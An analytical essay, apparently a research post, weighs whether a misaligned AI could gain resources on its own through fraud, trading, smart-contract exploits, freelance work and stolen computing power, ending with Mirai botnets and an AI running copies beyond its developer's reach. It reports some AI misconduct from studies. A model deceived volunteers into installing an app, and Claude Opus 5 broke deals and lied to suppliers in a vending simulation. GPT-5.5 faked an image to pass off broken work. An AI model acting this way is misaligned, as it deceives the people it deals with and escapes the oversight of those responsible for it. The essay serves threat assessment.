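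In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff did the early work of contacting people and gaining their trust. They followed scripts and could start without experience. Within the first few conversations, they had to find out each person's job, family situation, daily routine and investment experience so that the team could decide whether to continue. The fraudsters therefore begin with almost no situated knowledge of the victim, who supplies it herself. Because each fraud takes weeks of conversation, they also drop poor prospects early, which fits Herley's model.

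To find out whether an AI could do this work, the researchers had 22 volunteers exchange messages with two partners for a week. The volunteers believed both were people, but one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). Volunteers also reported more trust in the AI overall.

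This study is decent evidence that an AI can keep up a friendly deception for a week, but weak evidence that it beats professional fraudsters. The sample was tiny. The volunteers had agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, so the AI didn't have to get strangers to reply. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and they recommended a different app from the AI. Installing a free app is also a much smaller favour than handing over one's savings.

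All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said their operations used AI, mostly to translate, polish and draft messages, but none reported that it ran a whole scam. Trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for the AI, so the fall in C from $10 to 10 cents had not yet happened in this business. Senior specialists always took over when it was time to get the money, because they had to react to a victim's doubts as they arose, and a mistake could waste weeks of work. An AI might handle the part of the scam that needs little knowledge and still fail to get the money.

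Few safeguards seem likely to detect the scam before then. Three commonly used content filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations, which the researchers attribute to how innocent the messages look. Gressel and colleagues also cite an estimate that fewer than 0.05% of perpetrators are caught. That makes Herley's assumption about arrest reasonable for human criminals, though we can infer little from it about how often someone detects or blocks a scam without an arrest.

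### Losses, and fraud aimed at a single firm

The trials don't show how much money fraud makes. The best-known figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from the public. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints and $20.9 billion in losses, 26% more than in 2024. Dividing losses by complaints gives a rough idea of how much each kind of fraud takes from a victim:

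| Type of fraud | Complaints | Reported losses | Loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 |
| Advance-fee fraud | 7,762 | $156 million | $20,000 |
| Romance fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,000 |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.6 billion | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.0 billion | $123,000 |

These figures measure victims' losses, not criminals' profits, and they don't show how many attempts failed. Many people who report a phishing email have lost nothing, which lowers that average. Many victims never report anything. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that true losses are more than seven times the reported amount (beSpacific, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes*, 2026).

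The FBI also labelled 22,364 complaints as related to AI. These complaints involved losses of $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses. The true share could be considerably higher, because victims often can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote the messages.

Business email compromise is the clearest contrast to mass fraud. The criminal typically poses as a supplier or a senior manager and gets a firm to send a payment to the wrong account. A convincing request has to fit what the firm's staff expect, so it helps to know that a supplier is chasing a late payment, for example, or what the firm's usual invoices look like. Much of this information is in private correspondence.

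High gains can justify the cost of acquiring inside knowledge. If a criminal spent $1,000 on studying each firm and gained $123,000 from each success, he would break even with one success in 123 attempts. But there are far fewer firms than people, and a clumsy request may make the whole accounts department suspicious. The FBI's totals don't separate well-researched attempts from crude ones, so we can't tell from them how much of the $3 billion depended on inside knowledge.

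Investment fraud complicates the contrast, since it takes almost as much per complaint and nearly three times as much in total. Cryptocurrency schemes account for $7.2 billion of the losses. According to the FBI, organised groups in Southeast Asia run most of these schemes and typically make first contact through text messages, social media, advertisements or dating apps. They can take as much from an individual as other criminals take from a firm, without studying the victim first. But they have to keep the victim's trust long enough to take the money, and they currently use a lot of human labour to do it.

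## Making money from financial markets

An AI that traded shares or cryptocurrency wouldn't have to win anyone's trust, which is the part of fraud that still takes the most human labour. It would have to get past identity checks to open an account, but could then trade without talking to anybody. A losing trade is legal and sets off no alarm, so defenders would have almost no chance of catching a failure. Each trade can be small, and the AI could quickly see from prices how it went.

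A trader whose average trade loses money can't become profitable by trading more. Typical gains and losses in trading are similar in size, so someone with a small disadvantage only becomes more likely to lose overall as they make more trades. In fraud, by contrast, the money from one victim can cover the cost of millions of ignored emails. To profit from trading, an AI has to use the knowledge it has to find trades that make money on average.

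### Why public information earns little

Suppose a company's shares trade at $100, and one evening it announces profits that make each share worth $105. The first traders to see the announcement buy at any price below $105, which pushes the price up to $105. Someone who reads the news the next morning may understand it perfectly, but he has to pay $105 plus a broker's fee for a share worth $105.

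In *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970), the economist Eugene Fama called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" the available information. Investors can still make money in such a market, because shares have tended to rise over the long run and anyone can buy a fund that tracks an index such as the S&P 500. But they can't expect to earn alpha, the part of a return not explained by exposure to the market or to known investment styles. All investors together own the whole market and earn its return, so before costs, one can beat the market only if another falls behind it.

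Prices can't reflect everything, though. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that if prices did, nobody would earn anything from research. People would stop doing it, prices would stop reflecting its results, and research would become profitable again.

In their model, a trader can pay a fixed cost to learn something about a share's future return, or save the money and try to infer it from the price. The price gives away only part of the information, because it also moves for unrelated reasons, as when a family sells shares to buy a house. Traders keep taking up research until it no longer makes them better off. Leaving aside their attitudes to risk, this happens when:

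trading gain with the information − trading gain without it = cost of the information

So some return to research has to remain, but on average it only covers the cost of the research. This limits the profit available to an AI whose main advantage is reading quickly. It could go through every company's accounts for a few dollars, but so could anyone else who rents a similar model. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, cheaper information attracts more buyers, prices then reveal more of it, and the gain from having it shrinks. The information that still pays well is hard for others to get, such as how one company's orders are going this month, and much of it is situated knowledge.

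### How human day traders do

If trading required little knowledge of the world, newcomers who had learned the standard methods from books and courses should usually make money. Day traders, who buy and sell within the same day, are a good test of this because stock exchanges have complete records of their trades.

*Day Trading for a Living?* (Fernando Chague, Rodrigo De-Losso and Bruno Giovannetti, 2020) followed all 19,646 people who began day trading in Brazil's stock index futures between 2013 and 2015. Of the 1,551 who traded on more than 300 days, 97% lost money, despite getting quick feedback on their trades. Only 1.1% earned more than the Brazilian minimum wage, and 0.5%, or about eight people, earned more than a bank teller's starting salary.

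The results from Taiwan are similar, but they also show that a few day traders are very skilled. *The Cross-Section of Speculator Skill* (Barber, Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2014) covers the Taiwan Stock Exchange from 1992 to 2006, when hundreds of thousands of people day-traded in a typical year. It ranks traders by one year's returns and then measures their returns the next year. The top 500 went on to earn 0.379% a day after costs, which is a very high return. Fewer than 1% of all day traders could reliably beat the market after costs. *Learning, Fast or Slow* (Barber, Odean and others, 2020), on the same market, estimates that 97% of day traders were likely to lose money in future. Traders with a history of losses accounted for 74% of the trading.

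This is close to a record of well-informed people failing, which would count against the second premise, that early steps can succeed without situated knowledge. The evidence is imperfect because many of these people were overconfident, and an AI might be more disciplined. The Taiwanese study also doesn't establish how the top 500 succeeded, and they may have had better information or only better judgement. But an AI that relied on ordinary skill and public information would have had very poor odds.

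### AI models in trading contests

Since 2025, several groups have let AI models trade for themselves. The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1. In its first season, in October and November 2025, six leading models each received $10,000 of real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for just over two weeks. Two made a profit, but together the six lost between 28% and 30% of their combined $60,000. The final balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* add up to $42,298, while the losses in Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) would leave about $43,200.

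The next round, season 1.5, moved to tokens that tracked US technology shares. Eight models competed in four contests each, again with $10,000 per contest. According to a 2026 Bloomberg report published on ThinkAdvisor, only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, and the models lost about a third of the money overall. The models all traded the same few shares during the same fortnight, so the 32 results are not independent evidence. Still, a group of people trading at random, with low costs and no borrowing, would probably have done better.

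Nof1 plans to let models search the web and think for longer in season 2. On 27 November 2026, Sina reported that the season had not yet begun and that Nof1 would mainly test its own models.

Some of the losing models traded far too often. In the first season, the winner, Alibaba's Qwen, made 43 trades, while Google's Gemini made 238 and lost much of its money to fees and bad timing. In season 1.5, the best result came from a version of xAI's Grok that traded 158 times, while Qwen, given the same instructions, traded 1,418 times. A much smaller contest in July 2026 gave five agents about $1,000 each for a week. According to Cryptoast's *Trading crypto : les agents IA déçoivent*, only Grok finished ahead, by $3.69, and it never changed its portfolio.

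Other tests produced better returns, but the results are hard to interpret. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) had 21 models manage simulated portfolios at live prices for 50 trading days between August and October 2025. All 21 gained on US shares, by 1.8% to 6.3%. The S&P 500 rose by roughly 5% over the same period, so most would have done better to buy an index fund. On Polymarket, a site where people bet on events such as elections and ceasefires, 17 of the 21 lost money.

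Yu and colleagues argue that the models weren't merely guessing. They recalculated each model's returns as if it had acted on its decisions several days late, and returns generally fell. On Polymarket, the delay cost about 2%. For shares, the effect was tiny, and a two-day delay even raised returns very slightly.

In HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026), ten models each started with $100,000 and traded currencies and a few other assets for six weeks. Their results ranged from a 9.9% gain for Qwen to a 15.1% loss for DeepSeek, although an earlier DeepSeek model had come second in Alpha Arena's first season. The returns varied too widely over too short a time to tell whether Qwen was skilled or lucky.

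### Separating skill from luck

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) is the most careful attempt to tell the two apart. Wang gave six models simulated accounts of $100,000 and let them trade 56 large US companies in three periods: a rising market in 2026, a falling one in 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. Once every five trading days, each model received prices, indicators and already-published news headlines, then replied with its orders, which were filled at the next morning's opening price.

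During training, the models may have memorized what happened in 2020 and 2022, so Wang ran each period both with real names and with companies and dates disguised, for a total of 91 runs. In the disguised runs, the models usually did worse than an index fund when shares rose. They lost less when shares fell, mainly because they held so much cash.

| | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six AI models (lowest to highest average) | −0.6% to +8.1% | −8.4% to +1.4% | +0.9% to +25.4% |
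| S&P 500 fund | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
| Equal amounts of all 56 shares | +11.4% | −12.4% | +40.1% |
| Simple trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |

The 2020 figures for the 56 shares and the trend rule are inflated, because Wang chose companies that are large today and an investor in 2020 couldn't have known which those would be. But the models picked from the same list and still did worse.

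To find out how much of each return came from skill, Wang split it up with a standard regression:

return above Treasury bills = alpha + b₁ × market + b₂ × size + b₃ × growth + b₄ × momentum + noise

Each b measures how strongly the portfolio moved with one factor. The factors are the whole market, small companies relative to large ones, fast-growing technology companies relative to the rest, and recent winners relative to recent losers. An investor can get exposure to all of them cheaply, without judging any individual company. In the median run, these exposures accounted for 78% of the return, with gains and losses both counted by their absolute size.

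None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, but one year of trading is too short to detect anything but a large one. The standard error of a single run's alpha was about 7.2 percentage points a year, so an alpha would have had to be around 14% to be significant. The average over all the runs is better evidence. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to +0.1%, which makes a useful average advantage very unlikely.

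The individual trades didn't look skilful either. Wang replaced the share in each trade with a random one from the same industry, bought or sold on the same day, and repeated this a thousand times. On average, the models' trades ranked at the 54th percentile of these random alternatives, compared with the 50th expected from trading without skill. During the 2020 crash, the models held 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak and 14% at the bottom, and by the time most of the recovery was over they had bought back less than half of what they had sold.

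This noise also makes it harder for an AI to learn by trial and error, because it quickly finds out whether a trade made money but not whether the trade was a good idea. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. With that standard error, a trader with a true alpha of 5% a year would need about eight years of results to be reasonably confident that they weren't due to luck. Running more copies in the same market wouldn't shorten that time much if they made similar trades.

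### A headline rule that stops working

Wang also tested a simple rule for trading on news. The trader buys a company's shares for one day after a headline that it has beaten forecasts or raised its outlook. If the headline is that the company has missed forecasts or cut its outlook, the trader sells borrowed shares instead, and profits if the price falls.

On the 2026 data, the rule appeared to earn 32.0 basis points per trade (a basis point is a hundredth of 1%) over 444 trades. This calculation matched headlines to prices by date, as many tests of trading strategies do, so it treated a headline published at 4:05 p.m. as known at that day's 4 p.m. close. When Wang used the publication times and let the trader buy only at the next opening, the same rule lost 6.7 basis points per trade over 458 trades.

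If a trader put all his money into each trade in turn and always got the average result, $10,000 would grow to about $41,000 in the first case and shrink to about $7,400 in the second. Most of the difference came from 178 headlines that appeared after the close. Trades on these headlines earned an average of 103.0 basis points when matched by date, but lost 8.3 when matched by the correct time, because traders who reacted that evening had already moved the price.

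The AI models made much the same mistake. The five that regularly traded all preferred shares with good news, but a share's news score had almost no relationship to its return over the following week. When Wang removed the headlines for two of the models, their returns fell by only 0.3 percentage points, well within the range of chance. They didn't do measurably worse even when he attached the headlines to the wrong companies.

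A faster AI might still be able to trade on news before prices adjust. Wang found that shares in ten large companies moved by 0.40% relative to the market in roughly the first hour after earnings news. But a trader who waited until then made another 0.41% on average, after costs, by the next day's close. Those later returns varied so widely that the true average could easily be zero, so the data don't settle whether the opportunity exists. Testing whether speed helps would require minute-by-minute prices, which Wang had for just a few weeks.

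His results also apply only to some of the world's largest companies, which thousands of professionals follow. Share prices of small companies react to news more slowly. An AI might find more pricing mistakes there, but it could invest less money before its own buying moved the price.

### Are these tests too hard on AI?

Jim Moran, who tracks the contests on his blog Flat Circle, told Bloomberg that most are too short and noisy to support firm conclusions. At least one model made money in each of the 11 he followed, but the median model was profitable in only two. Bloomberg also noted that most professionally managed funds fail to beat the market, so the human standard is also low.

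*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) provides a longer record, covering six months of trading by thousands of agents with their users' own money. Neither of the two groups of agents showed any ability to predict which way prices would move. One group lost money and did worse than comparable human customers. Users chose many of the settings and wrote some of the instructions, so the agents weren't solely responsible for the losses, but the losses can't be put down to one bad fortnight.

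Another complaint is that the models lacked good information. In Alpha Arena's first season they saw only market data, and Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, told ForkLog that this was deliberately difficult, because language models handle long series of numbers badly. Moran expects the same agents to do better inside a leading hedge fund, with its private research and faster trading. He is probably right, but if an AI needs a hedge fund's research to make money, general knowledge isn't enough, which supports the sceptic.

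More public data may not be enough for an AI to profit from trading. Intelligent Alpha, an investment firm, gives models company filings, analysts' forecasts and web searches, and asks them to predict whether earnings will be above or below estimates. ChatGPT got 68% right in the last quarter of 2025. Such predictions are useful to an analyst, but a trader profits from them only if the price doesn't already reflect them.

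A more serious limitation is that Wang's models ranged from a small open model to mid-size commercial ones, and none was among the strongest available. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, ran a similar test on large Chinese companies, hiding the companies' identities and giving the models only prices. According to klementoninvesting, in *AI cannot pick stocks*, five of their ten models beat the Chinese index, and the best returned 85.3% against the index's 36.9%. But after the researchers removed the effects of market and style exposure, only Claude Opus 4.7, a much stronger model than Wang's, had positive stock-picking alpha, and its alpha was 0.2% over the entire test.

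So far, an AI model's general ability has been a poor guide to how well it trades. In Yu and colleagues' test, the correlation between a model's general ranking and its return on shares was 0.054, close to zero, and on Polymarket it was negative. The test covered only models from 2025, and a far more capable system might find patterns that they missed. Computerized trading can beat the market, as Jim Simons's Medallion fund did for decades with methods it kept secret.

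The last objection is that the public contests may contain only failures, because anyone with an AI that could beat the market would have good reason to trade with it in secret. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that when such strategies start working, "you will not hear about it for a while". No public test can refute this. But Izydorczyk also said that none of the AI traders he follows has yet shown a lasting advantage, and he blamed the lack of practical trading techniques in their training data. Lee's argument about knowledge in people's heads and private databases applies here, since trading firms keep those techniques to themselves and have unusually strong reasons to do so.

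The models do follow instructions well. When Wang told one of them to keep 30% of its money in cash whenever the market looked uncertain or risky, its average holding of shares fell by 30.3 percentage points. An AI could therefore probably use a profitable method or valuable private information competently if it first obtained it from somebody else.

### Markets whose rules are public code

An AI's general knowledge should be more useful in a market where nearly everything that matters is public. The closest example is the smart contract, a program that holds and moves cryptocurrency according to rules anyone can read. If those rules contain a mistake, anyone who finds it may be able to take the money, which is theft even though the program allows it.

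*AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits*, which Anthropic published in December 2025, tested whether AI models could take money from simulated copies of real smart contracts. Three leading models could have taken $4.6 million from contracts that thieves robbed after the models' training data ended. This shows that the models had the ability to exploit such contracts, but an AI couldn't earn that money now because thieves have already taken it.

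The study's search for new mistakes is a better guide to profit. OpenAI's GPT-5 examined 2,849 recent contracts for $3,476, or $1.22 each. It found mistakes worth a total of $3,694 in two of them. That is a profit of $218, before any cost of converting the cryptocurrency into spendable money or any penalty for getting caught.

By Herley's break-even rule, at $1.22 per contract and an average of $1,847 per success, a thief needs one profitable contract in about 1,514. GPT-5 found one in about 1,425, so this margin was narrow. With only two successes, whether the search made a profit depended on luck, and a single large find would have made it very profitable.

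Still, GPT-5 found the money without contacts or private information, while the trading models mostly failed to do so. This step seems to require little knowledge of the world and to earn a poor return. Better or cheaper models would improve the return until rivals used them too. They would also help developers find mistakes in their contracts before putting money in them.

### Starting with $10,000

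Even a brilliant trader needs a long time to turn a small sum into a large one. The number of years it takes is:

years = ln(target / starting sum) / ln(1 + annual return)

At 20% a year, $10,000 takes about 25 years to reach $1 million (ln(100) / ln(1.2)). Sustaining a 20% return is extraordinary, and is close to what Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway averaged over six decades. An AI would have to make 47% every month to reach $1 million in one year.

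The best day traders in Taiwan did much better than 20%. An AI that earned their 0.379% on all its money every trading day would reach $1 million in about five years. This assumption is generous, because even those traders didn't trade with all their money every day, and good opportunities can often take only so much money.

Borrowing could speed up gains, but it also makes mistakes more expensive. Alpha Arena's first season let models take positions of up to 20 times their own money. At that level, a 5% move in the wrong direction wipes out the account, and a trader who loses everything has to find new money before trying again.

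An AI with a small account would also struggle to pay for knowledge. If it spends $5 a day on the computing power it needs to trade, it spends $1,825 a year, nearly all of the $2,000 it would earn from a 20% return on $10,000. It could not buy data that costs $50,000 a year, but a fund with $100 million would recover that cost if the data raised its annual return by 0.05 percentage points.

Markets are much more useful to an AI that has already made its money some other way. With $10 million, it could buy better data and hire people who know how to use it. It could also buy an index fund and, in a year when shares rose by 5%, make $500,000 without any skill.

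## Earning money through online work and small businesses

An AI with no money to invest could still sell its work. A trader has to know something the rest of the market doesn't, but a freelancer can get paid for a good logo without knowing more than other designers. Much freelance work goes through websites such as Upwork, where clients post jobs and freelancers bid for them. To keep earning money there, an AI would have to open an account, find customers, deliver the work, get paid and maintain a good enough reputation to win more jobs.

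### Opening an account and finding a customer

General knowledge is enough to fill in the forms and write a profile, but an identity check requires a person whose documents match the account. An AI would therefore have to use someone else's identity, as North Korean remote workers have done.

A newcomer's chance of finding a first customer depends on how much clients care about past work. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, freelancers' profiles, education, job histories and ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired in the work most exposed to language models, while hourly rates became more useful. An unknown but low-priced seller therefore has a slightly better chance than before, though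 a good record still helps and demand for this work has fallen by about 7%.

Finding customers for a new business is harder, because nobody has posted a request for what it sells. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes how Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make him at least $20,000 in a year for 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment salespeople which parks and water projects local governments were planning. To produce the first issues, it read public agendas from 201 cities and counties, which gave it information that a salesperson might once have needed local contacts to get.

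Mollick found the plan plausible, and the model's estimate of its own chance of success was 20% to 40%. He stopped before the launch because he worried that customers would pay for a poor service, and he didn't know how well the model would handle sales and marketing. General knowledge was enough to design the business, but the experiment ended before testing whether it was enough to sell the service.

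### Delivering the work

The best evidence on whether AI agents can deliver acceptable freelance work comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test built from 240 finished projects. Most came from Upwork freelancers, and they include animations, floor plans, 3D models and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the mean price was about $630. An AI agent receives the brief and accompanying files for each project. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it.

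When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, the record was 15.8%, set by Claude Fable 5 according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. According to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news article, Fable 5.2 led the ranking of 10 November with 41.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%.

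The early failures had little to do with knowledge of particular people or places. Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI submissions, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. Some agents submitted eight-second videos instead of eight-minute ones. The researchers blame many of the failures on the agents' inability to check their own work and fix mistakes.

However, the test could hardly have revealed a lack of situated knowledge, because the researchers made sure that every brief contained enough information to finish the job and left out projects that required talking to the client. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on such self-contained tasks wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job.

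Work inside an organisation may be a harder test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. Perhaps they didn't know enough about how Epoch works, or they did the tasks badly. Missing knowledge is less of a problem for a freelancer, because the client can supply what the brief leaves out if the AI asks the right questions. Victims of romance scams similarly tell the fraudster about their jobs and routines.

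### Running a shop

Running a business also requires keeping track of stock, suppliers and money for months. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), language models ran a simulated vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed it well in its best run, but its shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The model treated its orders as delivered when they hadn't arrived, so it couldn't fill the machine. It wrote urgent emails about "critical business failure", a notice that the business had closed, and then complaints about fees charged after the closure. Knowing more about the neighbourhood wouldn't have prevented the mistake about deliveries.

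The current version of Vending-Bench lasts a simulated year and adds adversarial suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Each model starts with $500, and sales depend on the price, weather and season, so the models don't have to find customers (*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*). In summer 2026, Andon Labs, the company behind the test, had three models compete. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). It did so partly by cheating. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that it broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers. A real business that did this would probably lose its partners.

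Planning remains a problem in larger businesses. *AutoVend* (2026) had five agents manage a network of vending machines in which every restocking required a paid visit. Four of the five did worse than fixed rules for controlling stock. Such rules contain no insight into local people or places, so a lack of that insight can't explain why the agents did worse.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office that a Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, ran with Andon Labs' help. The shop lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked Claudius into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. The second phase used newer models and added machines in New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as it went on.

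Some of the early losses came from missing knowledge, which Anthropic could easily supply. It showed Claudius what each item had cost, gave it a web browser, and made it research prices and delivery times before making an offer. An AI manager, which ran on the same underlying model and shared many of Claudius's blind spots, was less useful. It approved requests to be lenient with customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

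Claudius also failed to use publicly available knowledge. It was ready to agree on a fixed price for onions to be bought months later, which a 1958 US law forbids, and it offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the shop, well below California's minimum wage. In another case, an employee's unsupported claims about a vote led it to announce that a colleague named Mihir was the new chief executive.

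Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful, which made them do business like a friend who just wants to be nice. If so, the losses are a poor guide to how a misaligned AI would do, since it might care much less about pleasing customers. Opus 5 showed little concern for its simulated rivals. But Claudius also had help that an independent AI would need to pay for. People delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and stepped in when customers were difficult, and it had to ask a human before every purchase. Its customers were curious colleagues in the same building.

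### Getting paid and keeping a reputation

Getting paid takes mostly general knowledge, plus a payment account in the name of someone who has passed the provider's checks. Claudius could ask customers to pay before it ordered anything, which reduced the risk of being cheated. Freelance platforms often offer similar protection by holding the client's money until the work is done.

A reputation is harder to keep, because each client can see earlier clients' ratings. An AI with a 41.3% acceptance rate that took ten typical projects from the Remote Labor Index would disappoint about six clients. A few bad ratings would lower its chance of winning the next job, so attempts from the same account aren't independent. The freelancers who supplied projects for the index had completed an average of 89 jobs each.

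The AI could try to protect its rating by checking its work and refusing payment for anything it had done badly. Results from the Center for AI Safety, which built an automated judge to open and inspect files as a client would, suggest that this would be difficult. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, but human evaluators accepted only 6.25%. Even if the judge's picks included every project the humans accepted, only about a third of them would have satisfied a client. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was malformed.

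So this step doesn't seem to require much situated knowledge either, but mistakes matter more than they do when sending emails. The AI has to do good work consistently or keep finding new accounts.

### The profit on a $200 job

Suppose each job pays P, the AI spends c on running the model, and clients accept a share a of its work and pay nothing for the rest. Before any platform fees:

expected profit per job = aP − c

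In its July tests, the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project and the other models up to $50. It meant these limits to be high enough for most projects to finish without reaching them, so the average cost was probably lower. The table uses the two limits as possible costs for a job that pays $200, the median price in the test.

| Model cost per job | 21.3% of work accepted | 41.3% accepted | 80% accepted |
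|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | −$7 | +$33 | +$110 |
| $150 | −$107 | −$67 | +$10 |

The first two acceptance rates are the November scores of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. The third is an assumed rate for an AI that takes only the jobs it does best. These might be logos, sound effects and written reports, which were among the early successes.

An AI would earn more from better-paid jobs if it could do them equally well. At the mean price of about $630, an AI with a 41.3% acceptance rate and a cost of $150 per job would make about $111 on each. But the most successful agent in the first round completed 2.5% of the projects and would have earned 1.2% of the money, because it mostly succeeded at lower-paid ones.

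All of these profits also depend on the price staying where it is. Anyone can rent Fable 5.2 for the prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which are $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes. Rivals with the same costs and acceptance rate would push the price towards break-even:

break-even price = c / a

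If the model costs $50 per job and clients accept 41.3% of its work, the break-even price is about $121 per accepted job. At an 80% acceptance rate, it falls to $62.50. Taking only easy jobs doesn't secure a profit, because those jobs are usually easy for rivals' models too. Clients can also rent the model themselves instead of hiring a freelancer.

Prices are already under some pressure. In a survey of digital freelancers in PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index*, 28.7% had been asked to lower their rates because AI could do the work more cheaply. Still, 45% had more work than a year earlier and only 15% had less. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found larger budgets for AI-related projects. Prices across the market haven't fallen to the cost of running a model, but some of the money clients still spend goes to people who correct AI's mistakes. In the PYMNTS survey, 36.6%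 of freelancers had been asked to fix or finish work by AI, and an AI working alone is badly placed to win those jobs.

### Making up for small margins with many copies

A small profit on each job might be enough if many copies of the AI worked at once. If 1,000 copies each completed one job a day and made $5 on it after all costs, including those of rejected work, they would make about $1.8 million a year.

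The AI would also need 365,000 jobs a year, about 85% as many as all 49,610 freelancers in Siddiq and Zhang's study completed together. Those freelancers completed about 2.26 million contracts in just over five years, or roughly 430,000 a year. The whole market is larger than this sample, but a newcomer seeking that many clients would probably have to cut its prices, and a $5 cut would remove its entire profit.

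The number of accounts is another limit. Those freelancers averaged about nine contracts a year each, so at their pace 365,000 jobs a year would take around 42,000 accounts. If each account did a job every day, the AI would need only 1,000 accounts, but it would still have to find 1,000 people's identities and build a reputation for each account. A platform might also become suspicious of a freelancer who finished 365 projects in a year, because the typical project in the Remote Labor Index takes a person more than a day. If copies of the AI made the same mistakes, they could lose their good ratings at about the same time.

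The plan is more realistic on a smaller scale. Using 20 accounts, twenty copies that each made $5 a day could earn $36,500 a year from 7,300 jobs. That is more than enough for the $10,000 trading account in the earlier example, but far too little to buy much expertise or computing power.

An AI that didn't have to pay for its computing power would do much better. At the break-even price of $121, rivals who spent $50 on each job would make nothing, while the AI would keep the $50.

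## Stolen computing power

Criminals already steal computing power from home devices, companies' cloud accounts and customers of AI companies. Most want money or a way to take websites offline. A misaligned AI might also want to run copies of itself where its developer can't switch them off, and computing power suitable for that is much harder to steal.

### Mirai and its successors

A botnet is a group of hijacked devices under one operator's control. The Mirai botnet, which appeared in August 2016, consisted mainly of home routers, security cameras and video recorders. Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, tracked it for seven months. Infected devices contacted random internet addresses to find new victims, so the researchers could estimate the botnet's size by monitoring 4.7 million addresses and counting the devices that tried to reach them.

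Creating the Mirai malware took technical skill but hardly any situated knowledge. The program tried to log in to internet-connected devices with a list of 62 username and password pairs, many of them factory settings that owners had never changed. The attackers didn't need to know who owned a camera or what it was pointing at. A failed login used almost no time or computing power, the result was immediate, and there were always more devices to try.

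Mirai infected about 11,000 devices in its first ten minutes and 64,500 in its first 20 hours. The number of infected devices doubled every 75 minutes at first, then settled between 200,000 and 300,000 in September. It briefly reached 600,000 in late November, after a new variant began exploiting a flaw in some home routers.

The botnet was better at causing damage than at making money. Operators of Mirai and its variants launched more than 15,000 attacks that flooded websites and networks with traffic. But most of the devices were in places that the black market considers poor sources of hijacked machines, according to Antonakakis and colleagues. Two of Mirai's three creators later admitted running a second botnet of more than 100,000 mostly American devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases*.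 They used it for click fraud, which earns money from fake clicks on advertisements. Krebs on Security (2017), a news site that was one of Mirai's early targets, reported that the scheme brought in about 200 bitcoin. This was worth just over $180,000 at the time, or about $1.80 per device for roughly three months' work.

One of Mirai's creators posted its source code on a criminal forum at the end of September 2016, and by mid-October newer botnets built from it had overtaken the original. Antonakakis and colleagues eventually found 33 separate groups of control servers. Because the operators competed for the same devices, Mirai removed rival malware from any device it infected.

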